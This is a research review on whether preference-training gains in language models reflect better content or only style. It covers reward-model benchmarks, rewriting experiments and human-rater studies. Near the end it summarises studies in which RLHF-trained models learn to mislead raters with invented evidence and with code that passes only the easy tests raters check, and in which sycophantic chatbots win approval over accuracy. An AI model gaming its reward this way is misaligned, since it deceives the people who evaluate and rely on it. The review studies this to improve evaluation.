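The best reward model of 2024 did worse than a coin on hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results after training on tens of millions of preference pairs, although its smaller models still scored only 55% to 70% on hard pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to make a reward model less sensitive to style by giving some of its training pairs more weight than others. The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer, in percent:

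| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model overall in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, new weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The new weights raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 14.0, while accuracy on normal pairs barely changed. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognizing good content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found the same trade-off between easy and hard pairs in earlier methods. The best Skywork model improved on all three kinds of pair, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

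But GPT-4o's rewriting changed more than style. It was supposed to remove only the Markdown, yet the good answers to safety prompts shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols can hardly make up more than half of a text, so GPT-4o probably cut content too. The concise versions certainly lost content, since the good answers to general questions shrank from 351 tokens to 40.

A reward model that prefers a long answer with one error to a 40-token summary has missed the error, but it may also be rewarding information that the summary lacks. Hard pairs therefore overstate the effect of style alone. Normal pairs are a fairer test of content because GPT-4o shortened both answers by about the same amount.

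*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a test built from 600 scientific ideas taken from research papers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 prepared 15 variants of each idea. Some change only the style, for example by making the text wordier, grander or more confident. Others change the substance by removing support or by adding a logical flaw or useful information, and some change both.

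Two annotators then compared a sample of the style-only variants with their sources and judged that about 93% had kept the scientific substance. The rate was 97.5% for simple paraphrases but 87.5% for a variant that combined grand vision, claims of novelty and promises of practical value. These rates are rough because there were only 40 pairs of each kind, but a greater change in style is plausibly more likely to change the content too.

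Losing the substance in 7% of rewrites could change which model wins. With 200 prompts, the invented 55% win rate at equal style would be 110 wins. If the rewriting damaged 7% of the trained model's answers and none of the starting model's, 14 of those wins could become losses, which would lower the win rate to 48%.

In the main experiment, language models scored the ideas for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Changing the style moved the scores of four general-purpose judges by 0.566 points on average, compared with a simple paraphrase. Some of this may be random variation, because the measure ignores whether scores went up or down. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185 points, but this isn't necessarily a bias, since a judge of clarity ought to respond to the writing.

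The same judges gave the more substantial version of an idea a higher score only 50.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so they may have done a little better than guessing. One specialized reviewing model's scores hardly varied with style when it also received background literature, but it never scored the more substantial version higher. So a judge whose scores don't depend on style isn't necessarily judging the content well.

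Ji and colleagues also tried leaving the ideas unchanged and addressing style in the judges' instructions. Asking the judges to consider style's influence hardly helped. Giving them a specific description of each text's style, written by a program trained for the purpose, raised the figure from 50.4% to 75.9%, but the effect of style on scores fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

### Can judges still recognize the source?

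Rewriting should also make it harder to recognize which model wrote an answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly by measuring self-preference before and after rewriting. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate other strong models gave the same answers, because a judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

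A small Qwen model gave its own answers a win rate 8.4 points too high. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in a humorous style, the excess was 5.9 points. For a small Llama model, rewriting in what the researchers call an attractive style reduced the excess from 18.7 points to 7.2. The test used 500 prompts, so the Qwen model's drop is about a dozen verdicts and could be mostly chance. The Llama model's drop is much more convincing.

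Some self-preference remained in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges were also responding to content, though the rewritten texts may have kept some of the original style. To check that rewriting had preserved the content, they represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and found that the originals and rewrites largely overlapped on a plot. This check was weak because the plot would probably look the same if the rewriter had changed a dose from 5 milligrams to 50.

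Computer programs can often identify which model wrote a text even after the text has been rewritten. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program that correctly identified which of five assistants had written a text 97.1% of the time. The patterns it relied on persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarized the texts, which suggests that they are partly in the content. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that programs could identify the source model better than chance even when the models were trained on the same data.

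Two versions of one model may be harder to tell apart than assistants from five companies. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that it is less clear how well identification works as models become more similar and the cues disappear.

A researcher needs to know only whether people like her raters can recognize the source. Correct guesses half the time are reassuring only if there are enough guesses, since 50% correct from 50 guesses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. If people do better than chance, she should again ask for their reasons, because they may have relied on the content.

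### Evidence from human raters

The judges in RM-Bench, SciStyleBench and the self-preference study were all language models or reward models, so these experiments show that style can change a model's verdict, but not how much it changes a person's. Dense paragraphs don't tire a reward model, so its scores can't show whether a layout makes reading easier for people. The model may also have learned a stronger preference for formatting than the people whose judgments trained it had.

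No published study seems to have taken answers from before and after preference training, rewritten both in a common style, and asked people to choose between them. We therefore don't know how much of an actual win rate, such as InstructGPT's 73.4%, would remain after such rewriting.

In the closest experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to write proposals for projects on language models and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. All the proposals used the same template, with fields such as the motivation and a step-by-step plan. Another 55 researchers and 24 of the original 49 then reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, and nobody reviewed their own.

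Before the review, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. The lead researcher compared every human proposal with its rewritten version to make sure nothing was missing. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

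This checks both content and recognition much better than the studies with model judges did, and it shows that the procedure is practical with human raters. But a language model chose the final wording, so the rewriting may have moved the human ideas further from their natural style than it moved the AI ideas. Si and colleagues mention that people may write in a more engaging and informal tone. If that tone helps an expert convey what is new about an idea, the rewriting could have made the human proposals seem less novel, even though it kept every fact.

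## What style does for readers when the content is the same

Rewriting two answers in the same style removes any effect their original styles had on readers. A style may have helped readers understand the answer or act on it, but it may also have only pleased them or made wrong answers look right. Raters could reward the style in any of these cases, so a win rate doesn't show which effect it had.

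### Measuring help, pleasure and misplaced trust

Suppose a researcher has instructions for descaling a coffee machine in two versions. One is in plain paragraphs and the other has headings, numbered steps and a cheerful opening. She gives each reader one version at random, and in half the copies of each version she changes a step so that the instructions are wrong. She can then measure four things:

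- Comprehension: how many questions about the text readers answer correctly.
- Task success: how many readers get the machine descaled.
- Stated liking: how highly they rate the instructions.
- Error detection: how much more often they trust the correct copies than the wrong ones.

| What the style does | Comprehension and task success | Stated liking | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps readers | Better | Usually higher | Same or better |
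| Only pleases them | Same | Higher | Same |
| Makes wrong answers look right | Worse when the copy is wrong | Higher, even for wrong copies | Worse |

A style can have several of these effects at once. Numbered steps could make both the correct and the wrong instructions easier to follow.

A style can make readers trust answers more without making them better at detecting errors. Suppose readers trust 70% of the correct plain copies and 40% of the wrong ones, and the trained style raises these figures to 80% and 50%. The gap is still 30 points, so readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, readers judge correctly whether to trust an answer 77% of the time instead of 69%. If only 20% are correct, the figure falls from 62% to 56%. The harm done by a convincing style therefore depends on how reliable the model is and how much damage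 a mistake does.

In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read explanations with three lengths and three degrees of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. People responded sensibly to expressions of uncertainty, so a model could help its readers by sounding less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, the kind of explanation made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

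Clearer writing can improve comprehension. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly gave 4,563 people either an original text on a subject such as law or biology, or a language model's simplified version, which was meant to keep as much of the content as possible. Readers of the simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly and rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. These gains are modest, and because the model was built to simplify, an ordinary assistant's style may not have the same effect.

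People can also like a style without finding it more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system and then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They more often said that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice, and they cited usefulness no more often than people who chose the other systems. A flattering system presumably also agrees with people more, so the three systems probably differed in content as well as style.

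How much readers say they like a text may also depend on what they know about its source. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts written by people, written by a language model, and edited by a model. When they knew which was which, 55% chose the edited abstract, but when they had to guess, they showed no significant preference. If the edited abstracts had been much easier to read, we would expect people to prefer them without the labels too.

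### Telling people they were wrong

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) give good evidence in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that readers value a style of writing even when it doesn't flatter anyone. They studied conversational receptiveness, psychologists' term for showing that you have considered someone's view while still disagreeing. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's perspective, hedges its claims and points out areas of agreement. For example, "You were rude to your sister" might become "I can see why her remark hurt, but I think your reply was unfair".

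The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Isley and colleagues chose 50 replies by people and 50 by language models, all telling the asker that they were in the wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human replies to be more receptive, and the other models rewrote their own, all under instructions to keep the verdict. The rewrites hardly changed the average length, adding 6.5 words to the human replies and removing 0.6 from the models'.

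Each of 200 participants then read five disputes, with the original reply and its rewrite side by side in random order. They rated the quality of each reply on a seven-point scale. They also judged which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to, and which writer they would rather go to with a problem of their own, both on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite).

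| Original reply written by | Gain in quality from rewriting | Asker would listen | Would go to for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| A language model | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.20 |

Participants seem to have valued the manner of the replies even when they had no wish to excuse the asker. They agreed about 62% of the time that she was in the wrong, and in those cases the gain for human replies was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, so the gain probably doesn't come from siding with her and wanting her let off gently.

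The ratings don't establish that receptive replies lead to better outcomes. The participants weren't involved in the disputes and were predicting whether someone else would listen. Nobody measured whether an asker apologized or changed her mind. Some of the 1.5 points may also come from removing rudeness or improving the prose, since popular Reddit comments can be harsh.

The rewrites may have changed the content slightly as well as the style. In a larger set of rewrites, 97.9% kept the verdict, but a rewrite can keep the verdict and still drop a reason for it or weaken a claim by hedging.

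The small gain for the models' replies is more relevant to preference training. These replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones, and people's preference for the rewrite was weaker the more receptive the original was. This suggests diminishing returns, so teaching this style to a blunt model might help its readers a lot, while making an already tactful model more tactful would do little for them.

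Isley and colleagues also asked two models to be more receptive from the start, without giving them a verdict to keep. They measured how often each model was more lenient when the asker told the story herself than when a neutral narrator told it, with 0.50 meaning no difference overall. The request raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote an ordinary reply first and then revised its manner, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. So a model can learn to deliver the same verdict more kindly, but rewarding it for kindness may also change its verdict. If that happens during preference training, some of what looks like a preference for warm style may be a preference for agreement.

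### A phrase that can be useful or empty

Counting a stylistic habit doesn't show whether it helps readers. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, or "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers often associate with chatbots. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human writers did.

Their example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", is useful if a user has just said that a faster processor didn't help, because she learns where to look instead. In two other situations it is just as accurate but not useful. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it raises an idea only to reject it, and if the answer has already ruled out the processor, it repeats what she knows.

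Peng and colleagues turned this into a series of tests. A use is defective if, for instance, it rejects something true or credits someone with a view they don't hold. It is optional if nothing in the context raises X, or if the correction adds nothing new. Otherwise it is substantive. Of 307 uses by the models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% were optional and 1.3% were defective. Of 33 uses by human writers, 63.6% were substantive and 33.3% were optional. The difference between people and models is uncertain because the human sample is small and a language model assigned the labels before an audit.

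They also tested whether automated judges could identify when the phrase was needed. Two language models compared each original answer with a version that kept only Y. When nothing in the context called for the correction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.63 and GPT-6.1-sol gave it 0.52, where 0.50 is a tie. Neither judge scored the original higher when the phrase was needed. Claude once wrote that the sentence was "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately.

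The training data seem to encourage the habit. In the public preference data for two open models, the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the phrase than the rejected ones. Both models also used the phrase more often after preference training, though other changes in the training could explain the increase.

These results show a problem with removing every instance of a habit. An editor who deletes every "not X, but Y" to make two answers style-neutral would remove many empty phrases and nearly as many useful corrections. If the editor left them all in, a model could earn votes for corrections nobody needed. The results don't show what readers think of the phrase, because Peng and colleagues didn't ask any.

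### Padding answers and cutting them short

Length raises the same difficulty. Longer answers may win because they look thorough or because they are thorough, and regressions on votes struggle to separate the two. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to do so by editing answers in two ways:

- He padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, with elaboration but no new facts.
- He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version really was more complete.

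A judge that only likes length should choose the longer version in both tests. A judge that likes completeness should choose the full answer over the shortened one but shouldn't prefer the padded version.

All five language models used as judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in at least 88% of pairs, but they disagreed about padding. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer over the original by a margin of 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o chose the two about equally often, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the original by a margin of 12 points.

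Not all judges, therefore, prefer longer answers. The Llama and Gemini models would probably reward a model for learning to pad its answers, while GPT-4o and Claude might not. But the test is small, and Claude's 12 points amount to six pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the padding, and some of it may have been helpful, since a beginner can learn from a second example even if it contains no new fact.

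No people took these tests, though they easily could. A researcher comparing a model before and after preference training could pad the starting model's answers to the length of the trained model's, which would be the closest thing to an active placebo for length. If the trained model then wins much less often, raters were probably rewarding length itself. The researcher could also ask comprehension questions afterwards to see whether readers had learned anything from the padding.

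### Wrong answers that look right

Two older studies did much to spread the idea that style hides faults. In 2023, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. The answers varied in factual accuracy, in spelling and grammar, and in length, with half about 50 words long and half about 100. One answer on managing stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute. Wu and Aji checked by hand that the answers contained the planned mistakes.

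Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. Everyone starts at 1,000, and a higher rating means more wins. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
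| Correct, with grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 and Claude-1 didn't, but they rated answers with major errors above correct answers in bad grammar. The experts put facts ahead of grammar and, when the errors were major, ahead of length.

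These results show that raters missed errors, but style is only part of the explanation. The crowd workers' Elo ratings are all close together, which implies that they would choose a long correct answer over one with several major errors only about 59% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with about 83% for the experts. The crowd workers may not have been checking the answers. A 50-word answer also has less room for content, so preferring a longer one isn't purely a matter of style. The experts judged only 200 pairs, and they were graduates, not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

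Wu and Aji's remedy was to ask for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 much better at judging accuracy but didn't significantly help the crowd workers. Presumably a separate question about accuracy doesn't help people who don't know that an answer is wrong.

*Style Outweighs Substance*, first released in 2024, asked judge models to score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models under test, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. However, the same judge gave all the scores together, so a good general impression of an answer could have raised its style score along with the others.

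They also damaged one model's answers on purpose. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge clearly penalized factual errors too lightly. However, the three changes weren't equally severe, because the false answers were otherwise intact, while the sarcastic ones were meant to be obnoxious. Extreme compression may also have removed useful content.

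The researchers built SOS-Bench in response. It combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers, so a model can't gain points by sounding good. It can show whether preference training made a model more accurate or safer, but not whether readers benefited from the style, because no one has to read the answers.

Later work suggests that some of these flaws have faded. Wu and Aji's model judges tended to favor whichever answer came first, but Soumik found almost no such tendency in the five he tested. Formatting also misled the best Skywork reward model much less often than earlier ones. However, the Mandarin results suggest that newer judges still strongly prefer some styles.

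People may not share those tastes. Soumik showed two people 30 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, but only one had headings and lists. The two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of his five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. He concludes that the judges are biased and that formatting has no real advantage in readability. The second conclusion goes too far, because two people's preferences don't show whether formatting helps readers understand or use an answer.

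Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) also found, in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, that people generally preferred concise, informal replies to academic questions from Reddit, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts may end up with a style that no group of people asked for.

### Do people endorse the styles they choose?

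Raters may reward a style without wanting it. For example, a person can say she cares most about facts but keep giving long answers high scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they value with what they reward, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then talked to several language models and scored a total of 29,347 answers from 1 to 100.

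The survey had no questions about length or formatting, but longer answers and those with more formatting scored higher. Among answers to the same prompt, scores were 5.6 points higher with a one standard deviation increase in length, and 1.9 points higher with the same increase in lists and headings. Length was more strongly associated with scores than any other measured feature, including how closely the answer matched the prompt.

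Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they valued a quality rewarded it more, and the result depended on how they measured the quality. When they used simple features of the text, such as counting numbers and names to estimate how informative an answer was, they found no reliable link between what people said and what they rewarded. When they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, people who cared more about a quality did give relatively higher scores to models that others saw as strong in it. This suggests that the stated priorities described impressions, such as "informative", rather than the text features that produce them.

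Length seems to be one of those features. When people chose a longer answer, they tended to describe it as more factual. The association is weak, and we can't tell from it whether the longer answers were more factual. A participant who rewards length may be trying to reward accuracy. If so, longer answers help her only if they are more accurate.

Some people seem to have wanted length for its own sake. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are rough because the program that searched the comments probably caught only about a fifth of the requests. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in others, so their comments predicted their taste in length better than their ranking of abstract qualities did.

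This is partial evidence that people endorse the length they reward. It may not apply to today's assistants, because the typical answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, and someone who wants more than that may not want 550. The data are also observational, so people may have preferred longer answers because they were more complete.

Asking people why they chose an answer can't settle the matter either. The reasons PRISM participants gave closely matched their impressions of the answers but had little to do with measured features such as length. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said urgency was their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency didn't predict when they wanted it. The researchers suspect that people cite urgency because they remember urgent emails more vividly and because wanting to save effort sounds less professional.

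People who count style as part of the training effect appeal to raters' choices, so it matters what the raters wanted. The appeal is convincing if a rater chose numbered steps because she wanted steps to follow. It is less convincing if she chose them because they made an inaccurate answer look accurate, since she wanted accuracy and the training gave her only the appearance of it.

A researcher could test why raters prefer the trained style by showing them the same answer in two styles and telling them that the content is identical. Raters who still prefer the trained style want it for its own sake or because it makes the answer easier to use. Those who lose the preference had probably been taking the style as a sign of better content.

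## Which research questions need a style-neutral comparison

Whether a comparison should remove style depends on the research question. A scientist who wants to know whether training taught a model any medicine needs a style-neutral comparison, because raters may otherwise mistake good layout for medical knowledge. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to test it with its style intact, since that is the version she would release.

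### Choosing the effect before the method

Drug trials already have a rule to this effect. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators in many countries share. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), researchers plan a trial in this order:

1. They state the objective.
2. They define the estimand that fits this objective.
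3. They choose a method for estimating it.
4. They plan sensitivity analyses, which check how far the estimate depends on the method's assumptions.

ICH also asks researchers to plan for events after the start of treatment that change what the measurements mean. In a trial of a new painkiller, for example, some patients may also take ibuprofen. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, the researchers use all patients' pain scores, including those of patients who took ibuprofen, to estimate the effect of prescribing the drug to people who can also take other painkillers. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, they estimate what the scores would have been if nobody could take ibuprofen. Both effects are legitimate to estimate, and they may differ a lot.

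Comparing language models without changing their style resembles the treatment policy strategy, and equalizing their style first resembles the hypothetical strategy. The analogy is loose because every answer has a style, whereas only some patients take ibuprofen. But ICH's advice that some hypothetical scenarios are of more interest than others still applies. For example, few people need to know how good the answers would be in the style of an encyclopedia, other than a company that plans to reformat them that way.

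ICH guidance on clinical trials requires a sensitivity analysis to estimate the same effect as the main analysis. A style-neutral win rate measures a different effect from the raw win rate, so it isn't a robustness check on the raw rate. A drop from 64% to 55% when the styles match would not make the 64% unreliable. To check the 55%, the researcher could have a second editor rewrite the answers in the same neutral style.

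### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

In 1967 the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished two purposes of a trial. According to *Making trials matter*, an explanatory trial tests a precise causal hypothesis, while a pragmatic trial informs a choice between treatments.

*Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues, 2025) retells an example in which a drug is supposed to make tumors more sensitive to radiotherapy, but patients have to take it for 30 days first. In an explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days before radiotherapy, so the drug is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, the control patients start radiotherapy immediately, as they would in ordinary care. If tumors grow during the wait, the drug could succeed in the explanatory trial and still leave patients worse off than ordinary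 care.

A style-neutral comparison is closer to the explanatory trial because it removes differences in style that the two answers would have in use. Showing ordinary users the answers as written is closer to the pragmatic trial.

Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, describe blinding as typical of explanatory trials and possibly less relevant to pragmatic ones, because it departs from ordinary care. People usually know which language model they are using, so a developer could justify showing the models' names in a pragmatic test, though the results would then include the effect of the models' reputations. But Monaghan and colleagues add that even critics of blinding patients mostly support blinding the people who assess the outcome. So a researcher who relies on raters to judge accuracy should still hide the names.

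*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* notes that real trials are neither fully explanatory nor fully pragmatic. Comparisons of language models can also mix the two, for instance by using prompts from real users but ratings from paid raters.

The table matches five common questions to designs:

| Question | What to do with style | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Will users prefer the trained model? | Leave it as written | Preferences of people like the users |
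| Did training improve knowledge or reasoning? | Equalize it if correctness can't be scored directly | Correctness |
| Do raters favor the trained model because they recognize it? | Leave it as written and vary the label | Change in score caused by the label |
| Did training teach the model to win approval without being better? | Test the answers as written and in a neutral style | Approval and correctness |
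| Which style features should a reward model ignore? | Vary one feature at a time | Reward and benefit to readers |

### Will users prefer the trained model?

A developer who asks this wants to know the total effect of training on her users' preferences. She should show both models' answers to her users' prompts, as written, to people who resemble those users. Equalizing the style could lead her to reject a model that people would have enjoyed, if its advantage was mostly in its layout, or to release one with better content but a style that people can't stand.

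A single win rate may hide disagreement among users. A rate of 64% could mean that every user prefers the trained model on 64% of prompts, or that 64% of users always prefer it and the other 36% never do. In the second case, the developer should probably offer both styles.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue that users differ a great deal in which models they prefer. Using public votes from Chatbot Arena, they ranked models separately for each of 115 active users and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, so under Bradley-Terry a typical user's ranking was almost unrelated to the overall one.

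Noise could explain much of this. Some users cast only 25 votes. If those votes covered all 20 models, each model would have appeared two or three times, and two people with identical tastes could easily get different rankings. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must also come from the methods, because both used the same votes. Bradley-Terry can give an extreme rating to a model that won its only comparison, whereas Elo moves each rating a little at a time. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry may be detecting individual tastes that Elo averages away, but it may just be more sensitive to chance. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would help distinguish these explanations.

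A developer comparing only two models has an easier task, but a win rate based on 25 votes from one user still has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. She would probably learn more by reporting a win rate for each group of users, such as programmers and students.

### Did training improve knowledge or reasoning?

A researcher who wants to measure how training affects correctness doesn't need raters' preferences if the questions have known answers. She can give both models the same questions and count the correct answers.

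Style can still affect the count of correct answers. If the scoring program accepts only responses that end with "Answer: C", a starting model that gives the correct answer in the middle of a paragraph gets no credit. Training that teaches only the format will then appear to increase the model's knowledge. The program, or a human grader, should accept a correct answer wherever it appears.

The researcher also shouldn't equalize the style by telling both models to answer in one line. If training taught the model to work through problems step by step, that instruction may remove the reasoning that makes its answers correct. Letting each model answer in its usual style and scoring only the conclusion is safer.

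Many questions, such as whether to accept a job offer, have no answer key, so the researcher needs knowledgeable raters to judge the responses. She also needs a style-neutral comparison, which estimates a controlled direct effect, to stop the raters from rewarding polish. If she keeps the original styles, she may conclude that the model has learned more about employment law when it has only learned to use headings.

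### Do raters favor the trained model because they recognize it?

A researcher can measure how much raters' beliefs about the source affect their scores by leaving the answers unchanged and randomly labeling them "older model" or "newer model". If she removed the style instead and the win rate fell from 64% to 55%, she might attribute all nine points to raters recognizing the model, when some of them came from the original style making the steps easier to follow.

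Author labels can greatly change how language models judge texts. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged texts labeled with the correct or a false author. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. Claude scored its own texts 28 points lower when they were labeled "Gemini", and Gemini scored texts up to 21 points higher when they were labeled "Claude".

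*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when the labels are real model names, it is unclear whether judges are favoring themselves or responding to a model's reputation. This matters for studies of self-preference. Here, reputation is part of what the researcher wants to measure, but she should use labels that match what her raters would guess, because a rater who recognizes the trained style may think "newer model" without having any company in mind.

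It also helps to include answers with no label, as in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose the trained model's answers average 66 points when labeled "older model", 71 when labeled "newer model", and 70 with no label. The unlabeled score is 80% of the way from 66 to 71, which we would expect if raters believe the labels and about 80% of them guess without a label that the newer model wrote the answers.

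### Did training teach the model to win approval without being better?

Suppose raters judge answers one at a time as correct or incorrect. Approval, the share of answers they accept, rises from 55% before training to 70% after it, but the share of answers that are correct rises only from 50% to 51%. A researcher who measured only approval would think the model had improved a lot.

She then has all the answers rewritten in a neutral style and checks that the same ones are still correct. New raters accept 55% of the starting model's answers and 58% of the trained model's. Approval now rises by 3 points instead of 15, so 12 of the 15 points depend on style. If raters judge both models' answers equally well, the extra correct answers account for at most one of the remaining 3 points. The rest may come from content that sounds convincing, such as an invented statistic, which a careful editor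 would have kept.

This doesn't yet establish that the style misled anyone. Suppose raters accepted 70% of the starting model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives 55% overall. Approval of 70% after training could come about in two very different ways:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raters' verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 40% | 35% |
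| Trained model, if the style helps raters | 99% | 40% | 20% |
| Trained model, if the style misleads raters | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Researchers need to report approval separately for correct and wrong answers to tell whether the style makes raters much better at recognizing correct answers or misleads them into accepting wrong answers as readily as correct ones. They also need to test the original style, because testing only neutral answers would show an increase of 3 points but not that the model's real answers mislead people.

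The model that scores higher on approval can score lower on accuracy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots, one more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user) than the other. On questions that rested on a misconception, a language-model judge rated the more sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time but more accurate only 23% of the time. A person who checked some of the verdicts mostly agreed with them.

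Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to answer this question with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference training with a reward model, to train small models on two tasks. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program.

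For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per story question and 10 students ten minutes per program. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose, and raters made more mistakes:

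| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it is a fair comparison of how convincing their wrong answers were. Rater laziness probably doesn't explain the result, since raters spent as much time on the trained model's answers as on the starting model's, or slightly more.

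It is less clear that style was responsible. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. These are mostly changes in content, so rewriting the answers in a neutral style would not remove them. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on simple tests that the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. An unattractive style can therefore also make raters more likely to accept a wrong answer, because the mistake is harder to find.

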